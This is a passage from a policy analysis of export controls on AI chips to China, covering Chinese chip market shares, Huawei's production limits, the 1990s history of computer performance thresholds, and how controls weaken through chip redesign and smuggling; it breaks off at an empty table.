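Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, measured how much each manufacturing industry depended on rare earths and how easily it could replace them. Inventors outside China filed far more patents for using these elements efficiently or doing without them. After 2010, export growth in industries one standard deviation more exposed than average rose by 0.35 percentage points a year, relative to less exposed industries and to the years before the shock, or just under 3 per cent over eight years. Similar industries in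 China had no such gain, although they still had plenty of rare earths.

This effect is small, but its direction is surprising, since one would expect an industry that loses a vital input to shrink. In the study's economic model, other countries suffer considerable losses in the short run, before inventors can respond, but new technology eventually offsets almost all of the damage.

The nearest parallel in AI is a better training method, such as DeepSeek's, that needs fewer chips. The comparison has limits, because a car contains only small amounts of rare earths and its designers can often use another kind of motor, whereas compute is one of the largest costs of an AI model. Chinese developers also benefit from efficiency gains made elsewhere, so a shortage is only one of their reasons to economise. But someone who looks only for a Chinese copy of Nvidia's chip would miss this kind of substitution.

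### Who supplies China's AI chips

By mid-2026, Chinese makers supplied more than half of China's AI chips, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Estimates of what is left for foreign makers vary widely, mainly because analysts count different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
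| Figures in Tom's Hardware | Nvidia and AMD, by number of chips | 59% | Not given |
| Bernstein, in Tom's Hardware | Nvidia | 40% | 8% (forecast) |
| TrendForce, in Deng | All foreign makers, in AI servers | 34% | 21% (forecast) |
| IDC, in Zhang | Nvidia, by number of chips | Not given | 34% (first half of the year) |

Bernstein is an investment bank, and TrendForce and IDC are market research firms. Their figures appear in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, in Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, and in Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-owned Global Times. The 90 per cent in the Tom's Hardware title is a TrendForce forecast.

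IDC's count for the first half of 2026 is the most useful, because it covers a period that has ended. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, which gave it 28 per cent of the total. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 per cent and Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip specialist, had 5 per cent. By this count, Cambricon shipped less than a fifth as many chips as Huawei, though analysts often name both as main winners.

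Nvidia's 34 per cent share is puzzling, since Huang said in May that the company's share of the market was zero. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) notes that IDC did not specify which products made it up, or whether they included Nvidia's most advanced chips. The figure may include chips that reached China through resellers or smugglers.

The size of the whole market matters more for security. If 678,000 chips were 34 per cent, the total was about 2 million in six months. Tom's Hardware gives 4 million for all of 2025, which is the same rate. So Chinese makers seem to have replaced Nvidia's lost sales without increasing the number of chips China received. Meanwhile, the world market for AI chips grew by more than 80 per cent in value, according to a Chinese think tank that Zhang cites. The two totals may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that China got far fewer chips than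 it would have bought in a free market.

The same think tank estimated that China accounted for 6 per cent of world supply and 20 to 30 per cent of world demand. On those figures, Chinese makers met between a fifth and a third of their country's demand by value. Their share of chips sold is much higher because that count excludes chips Chinese customers wanted but couldn't get, and because Chinese chips are generally cheaper.

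Forecasts for the rest of the year look optimistic. Chinese media reported that TrendForce expected shipments of Chinese high-end AI chips to reach 5 million in 2026, up 83 per cent. IDC's figures imply that at most 1.3 million Chinese chips shipped in the first half, so almost three times as many would have to ship in the second. But TrendForce is probably counting more kinds of chip than IDC.

### Whether the chips are good enough

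Huawei's current chip for running large models is the Ascend 950DT. The table compares the peak speeds of this chip and its planned successors with those of two Nvidia chips, using the TPP measure from the American rules. All the numbers come from the manufacturers' announced specifications, and those for 2027 and 2028 are plans.

| Chip | On sale | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,800 |
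| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | Late 2024 | 36,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | 2027 (planned) | 16,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 (planned) | 32,000 |

If Huawei keeps to its schedule, it will match Nvidia's H200 about three years after Nvidia started selling that chip, and will still be slightly short of the B200 four years after the B200 went on sale. By this measure, Huawei's chips are getting faster but not catching up with Nvidia's, since Nvidia's Vera Rubin is several times faster than the B200.

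Huawei is responding by connecting more chips. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), its systems will soon link as many as 100,000 Ascend chips, and the company says good connections can make up for weaker chips. This is Huawei's own claim, but the idea is sound, particularly for running separate copies of a model. It also requires more electricity, more space and more chips from factories already short of capacity.

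DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. On paper, together they would be as fast as about 81,000 H200s, roughly the number in the earlier example of an intelligence agency running 10,000 copies of a model. Chinese chips could therefore already be a serious substitute for that purpose.

Training is harder to move to Chinese chips than running finished models is. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, but use more Chinese chips to run them. A training run ties thousands of chips together for weeks, so slow connections and software faults cause more trouble. Zhang also lists the cost of adapting models and other software when switching between chipmakers. In July 2026, the Chinese computer maker Sugon announced that it had opened a cluster for 100,000 cards (circuit boards that carry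 AI chips), using only Chinese-designed chips and networking. A leading model trained from start to finish on such a cluster would be much better evidence that training can move than the announcement is.

### Factories, memory and lithography

Huawei can design more chips than Chinese factories can make. In 2026 it raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce. A company with unsold stock would not do that, so the shortage is probably real.

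One limit on output is yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. If a wafer holds 60 large AI chips, a factory gets 24 working chips from it at a 40 per cent yield and 36 at 60 per cent, an increase of half without any new machines. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that Huawei's yield had reached about 40 per cent, double the level of a year before. Huawei doesn't publish its yield, and it could easily have changed since.

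Yield depends partly on lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows them to print very fine patterns. ASML is the only company that sells these machines, and it can't sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines with longer wavelengths and print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds another chance that a misalignment or a speck of dust will ruin the chip. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) describes the lack of ASML's best machines as a bottleneck that won't go away soon.

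AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The leading suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and American controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying their latest products. Huawei says it designed the memory in the 950 series itself, but it has revealed little about how much it can produce.

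China's largest memory maker, CXMT, reported revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) for the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier. Its chief executive credited new capacity and better yields, but also higher prices during a worldwide shortage. The results cover memory in general, so they don't show that CXMT can make enough of the kind that AI chips need.

The accounts of other companies also suggest that factories are the main constraint, since chip designers can grow only as fast as someone can manufacture for them. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, increased its revenue almost nineteenfold over the year to the third quarter. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, grew by only 6 per cent from the previous quarter. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and SMIC makes many products besides AI chips.

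### A growing share of a smaller supply

A country can get most of its AI chips from domestic makers and still have a severe shortage. Suppose it receives 1,000 chips a month, 30 per cent of them domestic. After a control, the domestic share rises to 90 per cent, but the total falls to 500. If a domestic chip does half as much work as a foreign one, the monthly supply of computing power falls from the equivalent of 850 foreign chips to 275.

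| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic chips | 300 | 450 |
| Foreign chips | 700 | 50 |
| All chips | 1,000 | 500 |
| Domestic share | 30% | 90% |
| Computing power, in foreign-chip equivalents | 850 | 275 |

Domestic makers tripled their share of the market while increasing their output by only half, because the country's total supply of new chips fell by 50 per cent. Its new computing power fell by 68 per cent. A newspaper and an official could both be right if the newspaper reported that domestic makers had nearly taken over the market and the official said that the control had cut the supply of computing power by about two-thirds.

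Whether the control still works after a few years depends on growth rates. Suppose that without it the supply would have grown by 50 per cent a year from the original 1,000 chips. If domestic makers also grow by 50 per cent a year from 450, they never catch up. If they double their output every year, they catch up in number of chips after about 2.8 years, but take longer to catch up in computing power unless their chips improve. A domestic industry that grows fast from a small base can therefore leave a control effective for years and then make it useless fairly suddenly.

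In this example, the domestic share would have risen even if domestic makers had not increased production. Someone judging a control should therefore look for the total computing power delivered each year and treat market shares as a supplement.

### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia

Chinese chipmakers get some of their protection from their own government. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Chinese companies need the government's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese official guidance and state media warned companies not to rely on American chips.

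Beijing acted more forcefully against the H200. Howell writes that in January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents the chip was "not permitted" to enter the country, although BIS was ready to license it. The government also told technology companies to stop ordering it. It later let a few of them import some, but used informal guidance to limit imports and steer buyers towards Chinese chips.

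When the United States and China both restrict imports of the same chip, only the tighter limit affects how many are sold. Suppose Chinese companies want 80,000 H200s, American rules allow 50,000 and Beijing allows 10,000. The companies would get 10,000 with or without the American limit, so it would be wrong to blame that limit for the sales Huawei gains.

For more powerful chips, such as Blackwell, the American ban may well be the tighter limit. Beijing might let companies import enough to train leading models while still making them buy Chinese chips to run models. Nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure, because Washington has never offered to allow sales of these chips to China.

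Lifting the controls on the H200 did little to win back the Chinese market, which critics who say that controls hand that market to Huawei have to explain. Beijing also turned American chips away, which is hard to reconcile with supporters' claim that China is desperate for them. The most likely explanation is that Beijing wants computing power but, after the H20 reversals, is more worried about being cut off again. If so, the controls have changed Chinese policy in a way that relaxing them can't quickly undo.

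### Did the controls create the competitor?

People who think China would have built its own chip industry without the controls point out that it set up a national chip fund in 2014 and announced Made in China 2025, a plan to build up advanced manufacturing, in 2015. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argues from these dates in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that the controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency and only made its goals harder to reach. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* also notes that China's official plans already called for less dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment when the US cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in April 2018.

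Han and colleagues offer some independent support. They measure China's dependence on US technology by how often Chinese patents cite American ones, and find that it peaked around 2009, years before the chip controls, and then declined. Their data cover all technologies, though, so chips could have followed a different path.

The dates are weaker evidence than they seem. FDD places the start of American chip controls after 2019, but the US had already restricted exports of many electronic goods in 2007 and blocked exports of Intel's processors in 2015. Some of China's early plans may have responded to those measures. Plans also don't guarantee success. China became a leading maker of solar panels and electric cars without any comparable American embargo, but its C919 airliner, another state priority, still uses Western engines.

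Those who think the controls created the competitor can point to what Chinese customers bought. After China had funded its own chipmakers for ten years, Nvidia still had 66 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2024, by Bernstein's estimate. Its share collapsed only after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and Beijing discouraged companies from going back to it. Private money has also moved towards self-sufficiency. Morgan Stanley estimated that about 60 per cent of the companies listing shares in 2026 contributed to it, up from 41 per cent in 2022, according to TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls are producing "a more unified, urgent, and technologically ambitious push".

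Huawei's history fits parts of both accounts. It announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, before it was on the Entity List and four years before the first AI chip rule, so the controls did not create them. TSMC manufactured the early Ascend chips in Taiwan, on some of the world's best equipment. American restrictions then forced Huawei to move production to less advanced Chinese factories. Later rules on Nvidia's chips gave Huawei many customers, but it has not been able to supply them in full.

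On this evidence, the restrictions on Nvidia's chips sped up the switch to Huawei's, while the restrictions on factories, equipment and memory slowed the growth of Huawei's output. Up to 2026, the second effect seems to have been stronger, since Chinese companies were still short of chips and Huawei was raising its prices. The balance would change if Chinese factories learned to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory or got a working EUV machine, because Huawei could then make enough chips for customers who had already rewritten their software to run on them.

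## How controls on computers weakened in the 1990s

A control can also lose its effect without the target building anything, because ordinary products reach the performance that once required a licence. Computers in the 1990s are the best-documented case. The US government published a performance threshold and raised it seven times between 1994 and 2002. Congress's auditors repeatedly asked whether technology had overtaken the old threshold or officials had chosen to abandon it.

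### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

In the early 1980s American and Japanese companies made almost all of the fastest computers, so their two governments could control them. In 1984 the governments agreed to coordinate their exports, including those to non-communist countries, which CoCom did not cover. According to *Building on the Basics*, the 1995 Stanford study, they at first kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Like TPP, MTOPS measure a computer's peak arithmetic speed and allow for the length of the numbers it handles. Each country could also take 30 days to review the other's licence applications.

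The threshold soon covered ordinary commercial products. On Bill Clinton's first visit to Silicon Valley after his election, an employee of the computer maker Silicon Graphics asked him to raise it because the company's workstations now exceeded it. In September 1993, a government report on promoting exports proposed raising it to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan would agree only to 1,500, which became the new threshold in early 1994.

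From 1996, the American threshold depended on the country and the user. The table gives the levels that McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* for the group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The figures for 1992 and 1994 are the levels at which any computer counted as high-performance.

| Date | Military and weapons users (MTOPS) | Civilian users (MTOPS) |
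| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Another increase, in February 2000, took the civilian level to 20,000.

Over ten years the main threshold rose from 195 to 190,000, a factor of about 974, doubling about once a year on average. The civilian level, however, stayed at 7,000 for more than three years and then rose 27-fold by January 2002. The level for military users rose 95-fold from its 1996 value, because officials stopped treating them separately in 2000. Controls therefore loosened most for the buyers who raised the most concern, although officials could still use a separate power to block sales of any computer to a weapons programme.

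Faster chips explain only part of the thousandfold rise in the threshold. Under the usual version of Moore's law, a chip's performance doubles every 18 months, or grows about a hundredfold in ten years, which would have raised the threshold from 195 to about 20,000 MTOPS. Much of the rest probably came from putting more processors into one machine. The 2002 threshold matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, each rated at about 6,500 MTOPS.

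Ordinary desktop computers took years to overtake the early thresholds. A personal computer with a fast Pentium II chip was rated at 408 MTOPS in 1998, about twice the 1992 threshold. New desktops in 2004 ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many exceeded the 1996 threshold for Chinese civilians.

### Why computers became harder to control

At a Senate hearing in September 1998, William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, explained why the controls had weakened (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). He brought a new IBM chip, smaller than his fingernail, that would run at well over 2,000 MTOPS, so a computer with just one of them would exceed the threshold for a Chinese military buyer. He said factories were already making millions of chips that ran at about 500 MTOPS, and argued that the debate should be about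 chips rather than the computers that contained them.

Buyers could also upgrade a computer after it was exported. Manufacturers were designing machines that accepted extra processor boards, in some cases without being switched off. A customer could buy a machine below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence, and later raise it to 5,000 or 6,000. This was a weakness in the rule, but when GAO (then the General Accounting Office) asked government agencies for cases in which countries of concern had broken the rules this way, they provided none.

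Clustering, or linking many small computers to work on one problem, was another way around the threshold. It was an imperfect substitute for a single powerful machine because the computers in a cluster have to exchange data, and the slowest part holds back the rest. The Stanford paper argued that clustering should not yet determine the threshold. As late as October 2001, a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not provide the same capabilities as a single high-performance machine.

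Reinsch's best evidence was that his staff had found dealers on the internet in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering second-hand computers, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. The United States required permission to re-export an American machine, but the German and British governments told GAO that they did not enforce this rule. The more machines American companies sold to allies, the more were available to resell, even if no foreign company made anything comparable.

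### The Stanford estimate

The Stanford study, which the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned, used its three premises (need, ability and controllability) to set a lower and an upper limit for a sensible control threshold. The lower limit was the performance below which controls could no longer work. The upper limit came from the least demanding military applications that needed more performance than the lower limit.

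For the lower limit, the study considered these features of a computer:

- its performance, and how easily a user can increase it;
- its physical size;
- the number of units that manufacturers have made;
- the number and kinds of companies that supply the technology;
- the number and kinds of distributors and resellers;
- the time it takes to develop a new product.

GAO's summary of the factors also includes the price of the cheapest version. Time on the market mattered too, because after about two years early customers were replacing their computers and selling the old ones, and the manufacturer might no longer know where those machines were.

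The study put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. It projected that the limit would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. GAO and government officials gave the 7,500 figure as 7,000. The study also found two groups of military applications. The first, in research and development, started at about 7,000 MTOPS. The second started at about 10,000 and included detailed weather forecasts for military operations and defence against anti-ship missiles.

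On these numbers, there would soon be no useful threshold. In 1995 a threshold of 6,000 could work and would protect both groups of applications. By 1997 it would be too late to protect the applications at 7,000, but a threshold between 7,500 and 10,000 could still protect the second group. Once the lower limit passed 16,000, it would be too late for the applications at 10,000 as well. The authors expected that most national security applications would be possible on uncontrollable computers before the end of the decade, if they weren't already. They recommended reviewing both limits at least once a year.

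The framework was careful, but its authors had only about three months for the whole study. They wrote that data on how military applications used computers were inadequate and often did not exist.

### GAO's objections and the replies

In September 1998 GAO criticised both the study and the government's use of it. GAO found no empirical evidence that machines at these levels were uncontrollable. The study had not estimated what controls would cost, and its tests were vague. For example, it put the point at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere between 200 and several thousand units.

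The government had also not analysed the threat. Commerce and Defense had asked the Stanford team to assess how countries of concern could use the computers, but the team covered only American uses. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how such countries could use them for nuclear weapons, but Commerce did not obtain it before the decision. An Energy Department study in June 1998, more than two years after the change, concluded that the computers could help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions.

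GAO also found little foreign supply. Of three Japanese companies that competed worldwide, two reported no sales to the group of countries that included China and Russia, and the third supplied figures GAO could not use. One German company had made several sales to those countries, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. China's own machines were thought to reach about 2,500 MTOPS, and Russia had probably never built one above 2,000.

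Seymour Goodman, the study's principal author, and his coauthors did not accept all of this criticism. According to GAO's account at the Senate hearing, they considered their information sufficient for their theoretical approach. They were less sure of their definition of "uncontrollable", and conceded that they had not shown that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS met it. Goodman said the threat analysis was missing because the government did not collect the necessary data systematically. Reinsch added that companies had given Goodman's group confidential sales figures that it was not allowed to publish.

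Reinsch's main reply was that GAO was wrong to focus on foreign availability. He argued that a weapons laboratory needs perhaps four to ten computers and can get American ones from a dealer. He is right that a few machines are much easier to obtain than a few thousand. But by that reasoning, almost any product small enough to smuggle is uncontrollable, so his argument still needs evidence of how long it takes the laboratory to get those few machines and how much it costs.

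He also said that the market had confirmed the study's forecast. GAO's export data support this only partly. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 3,967 computers of at least 2,000 MTOPS, but only 329 exceeded 7,000. That is near the bottom of the study's range for how many machines become hard to track. The count excludes machines sold in the United States and those that buyers later upgraded, so the true number was higher. Still, "widely available" overstates how common 7,000-MTOPS machines were in 1997, and it fits machines of 2,000 to 3,000 MTOPS much better.

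### Controllability depends on the price

The Stanford study defined uncontrollability as a relationship between how hard an item is to control and how willing government and industry are to pay for controlling it. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, asked whether a computer could therefore be uncontrollable just because nobody wanted to spend the money. GAO's witness, Harold Johnson, agreed that one could read the definition that way.

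This makes the missing threat analysis more serious. Reinsch acknowledged that his department had asked what it could control before considering national security. He thought it pointless to analyse harms that nobody could prevent, and noted that a personal computer was enough to design a nuclear weapon. But how much a government should spend on a control depends on the harm it would prevent. If the definition of "uncontrollable" depends partly on what a government is willing to pay, officials need some idea of that harm before they can decide whether an item is uncontrollable.

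After Congress required officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS in the countries of most concern, Reinsch estimated that a six-week trip to check 20 of them would cost $30,000 to $40,000, or $1,500 to $2,000 per machine. American companies exported 171 such machines to those countries in fiscal year 1997. At that rate, visiting them all would have cost about $260,000 to $340,000 in travel, a tiny fraction of the $10 billion of exports that he said the 1995 policy affected.

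The visits were also of limited use because they could confirm where a computer was, but usually not what it was doing. Access was a bigger obstacle than cost. China did not agree to any visits until June 1998. In January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding, and the Chinese government dictated their timing.

### Fewer licences, and computers in weapons laboratories

Officials approved 395 computer licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, while exports of high-performance computers grew about elevenfold. Part of that growth reflects faster products, since more models exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Officials refused only one application in 1995, compared with six in 1997, so refusals were rare under the old system, though it may have deterred some sales.

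Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, often without the government's intelligence. China received 77 of these computers between January 1996 and September 1997, none under an individual licence. GAO found that some manufacturers reported their resellers as the final users, and one gave the purpose of several machines as "resale".

The best-known failure was in Russia. After the United States had refused several requests for computers for nuclear work, Russia obtained IBM machines for Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. GAO counts 17 computers, and McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking US export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States wanted the computers back, but after two years of negotiation Russia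 moved them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

Reinsch called the sale a plain violation of the rules, not a gap in them. That is fair, but the 1996 changes had made exporters responsible for spotting such buyers. The case also counts against the claim that denying buyers these computers was pointless, because a laboratory that could easily have bought equivalent machines elsewhere, or linked personal computers together, would have had less reason to go around American licensing.

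A similar problem arose in China in 1997, when a Hong Kong distributor for the American company Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to an institute in Changsha that did weapons research for the military. The computer went back to the United States that November.

Congress reacted in the defence act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify Commerce before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries of most concern. Officials had ten days to object, and they objected to about 15 per cent of notices. The companies that GAO asked reported no lost sales as a result. The act came before the House select committee on China, known as the Cox Committee, although McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the act as partly a response to the committee. The House set up the committee in 1998 and published its declassified report in May 1999.

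The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999) reported that workstations recently bought from the United States had greatly increased China's computing power. The committee accepted that China did not need machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more to design warheads, but said they could be used for that purpose. It was also concerned that China would use them to maintain and improve its existing weapons. The committee found that Chinese users were clustering cheaper computers and that the line between private and state companies was blurred.

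These findings support both sides. Clustering made a performance threshold less effective, as Commerce had said. But the committee wanted more information and better checks, including an annual threat assessment and lower thresholds for China if it refused inspections. Two months after the report appeared, the Clinton administration announced it would raise the thresholds for China.

### The 2002 increase

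The last large increase in the threshold is the clearest example of a technical argument that also served a commercial interest. According to GAO, an industry group called the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports prompted the increase with a letter. In his report to Congress, the president justified the new level of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and he named ten companies as suppliers.

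GAO contacted all ten. By May 2002 only Unisys, an American company, was making such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one. A market research firm found that manufacturers had shipped none in the first quarter of 2002. Commerce had done no formal study of foreign availability. Officials said this was because the industry had made its case informally.

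The report to Congress also left out most of the security analysis that the law required. Computers at or below the new level could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs, so almost any military use might have been relevant. Defense officials told GAO that the level was based on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses.

The State Department conceded that the report had gaps, but argued that advances in clustering had made these computers uncontrollable anyway. The Defense Department's analysis of October 2001 suggested that they could still be controlled. Clustering was improving quickly, so the State Department's claim may only have been premature, but the report to Congress didn't make that argument.

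Washington also raised the threshold without waiting for the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who kept theirs at 28,000 MTOPS. An American company could now sell China a computer of 100,000 MTOPS without a licence, while a Japanese or German competitor needed one. The immediate gain was probably small, since the Commerce Department had received only 16 applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS in 2001 and approved all but one. But industry representatives had told Defense Department officials that China was the long-term market and that foreign competitors would capture it if the threshold stayed the same.

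None of this shows that companies dictated every increase. At the 1998 hearing, Senator Fred Thompson called the Stanford study "pretty clearly based on commercial interests more than anything else". Johnson was more cautious, noting that the government had set the military threshold at 2,000 MTOPS, although the study had concluded that anything below 4,000 was uncontrollable. He argued that strong pressure from industry would probably have produced a higher number. Reinsch openly argued that commercial success served security, because the armed forces provided less than 10 per cent of computer companies' business, so export profits had to pay for much of the research the Pentagon relied on.

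In 2006 the government replaced the MTOPS measure. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS rated systems built from cheap, widely available processors as equal to specially ordered machines of greater military importance. A review in 2004 had identified a class of high-end machines that governments could still control, and a better measure for identifying them. The term "uncontrollable" was therefore accurate for commodity machines but too broad for computers in general, and control had been difficult partly because MTOPS did not distinguish commodity machines from specially ordered ones.

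### What to ask when someone calls an item uncontrollable

GAO told Commerce in 1998 that a realistic judgement would need actual data, an estimate of enforcement costs, and a comparison of alternatives. The computer cases suggest asking for the following:

- **Counts of existing items.** How many units at this performance have companies sold, and where are they? A forecast needs a date on which someone will check it, as GAO did with the ten companies.
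- **Sales to the target.** Which suppliers outside the control have sold it comparable items? If the item comes from resellers, how many can the target get, and how much extra time and money do they cost?
- **Proof that the workaround works.** Has anyone used upgraded or clustered machines for the dangerous application, and how well did they perform?
- **The cost of enforcement and the harm it would prevent.** Without both, "too expensive to control" is only a statement of preference.
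- **Narrower alternatives.** The Stanford authors proposed in 1998 that officials should license each computer at the highest performance it could reach after upgrades. GAO thought this would make some machines controllable again. It also suggested modifying exported machines physically so that buyers could not upgrade them.
- **The source of the claim.** Who asked for the change, what would they gain, and did officials check their figures independently?

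## How controls on AI chips weaken through redesign, smuggling and rented computing

Export controls on computers weakened in the 1990s as ordinary machines caught up with the thresholds. The best AI chips are still scarce and come from few suppliers, so the controls on them have weakened in other ways. Nvidia has designed chips that fall just below the limits, smugglers have moved chips through third countries, and Chinese companies have rented chips in foreign data centres. Redesign is legal, and most renting was legal until November 2026.

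Analysts compare these routes by counting all chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023 and has the same TPP as the later H200 but less memory.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The October 2022 limit of 4,800 TPP applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of about 5,000, met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It then sold a similarly slowed version of the H100, which has more than three times the A100's TPP, as the H800.

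Slow connections between chips mainly hamper training. DeepSeek's engineers greatly reduced this handicap by arranging their training run so that the H800s kept calculating while data was in transit.

In October 2023 BIS revised the rule and dropped the condition about connections. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies getting around the TPP limit by selling several small, fast chips in place of a large one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that exporters also had to notify BIS before shipping some chips just below the main limit. One notification tier began at a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below that at 2,368.

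The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but its memory was faster than the H100's, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. When a model generates an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often determines how fast the model runs. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed. BIS did not address this until April 2025, when it told Nvidia that chips with the H20's memory or connection speeds needed a licence.

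According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban, equal to about 220,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. An H20 has 15 per cent of an H100's total processing performance, so China bought about 1.5 million chips at roughly $12,000 each. In memory speed, those chips equal about 1.75 million H100s. Measured in H100s, the imports are therefore about eight times larger for a buyer who wants to run models than for one who wants to train them.

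H20s were in China before April 2025 because officials had decided to allow chips of that kind. Redesign therefore points to a badly chosen limit more than to poor enforcement. BIS took a year to respond to the A800 and more than a year to respond to the H20, and Chinese companies kept the chips they had bought in the meantime.

### Counting smuggled chips

Smuggling usually begins with an ordinary sale outside China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes shell companies that buy small lots of chips from resellers in various countries and ship the chips on, sometimes labelled as tea or toys. Smugglers can also set up a real cloud company abroad, buy chips in bulk from server makers, install some of them and send the rest to China.

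CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year, or plausibly a few thousand. For 2024, CNAS's median estimate was about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers extrapolated from cases in the press, running a model many times with different assumptions about the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called the listings data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers can easily advertise chips they don't have.

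The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling barely weakens the controls or seriously undermines them.

Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled by the end of 2025 in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived, and undetected smuggling. In a simplified version, if half of those chips reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 141,000 / 0.25 = 564,000. At a detection rate of 10 per cent, the total would be 1.4 million, and at 80 per cent it would be 176,000. The real rate is unknown, and Epoch AI based its assumption of about a quarter partly on research into tax evasion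 and corporate fraud.

It then estimated the Chinese black market directly, by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute, excluding chips rented abroad.

Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the chips allegedly smuggled, so a mistake about either would change the first method's result considerably. One concerns the Singaporean company Megaspeed. In the other, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the indictment, the prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of those servers to China.

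The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says the firm's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Gigawatts measure electric power, so the number of chips depends on the model. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would equal about 1.1 million H100s. A B200 uses about 2 kilowatts, so the same power would equal 750,000 B200s, or 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* used the upper end of a similar range.

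| Estimate | Period | Amount | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
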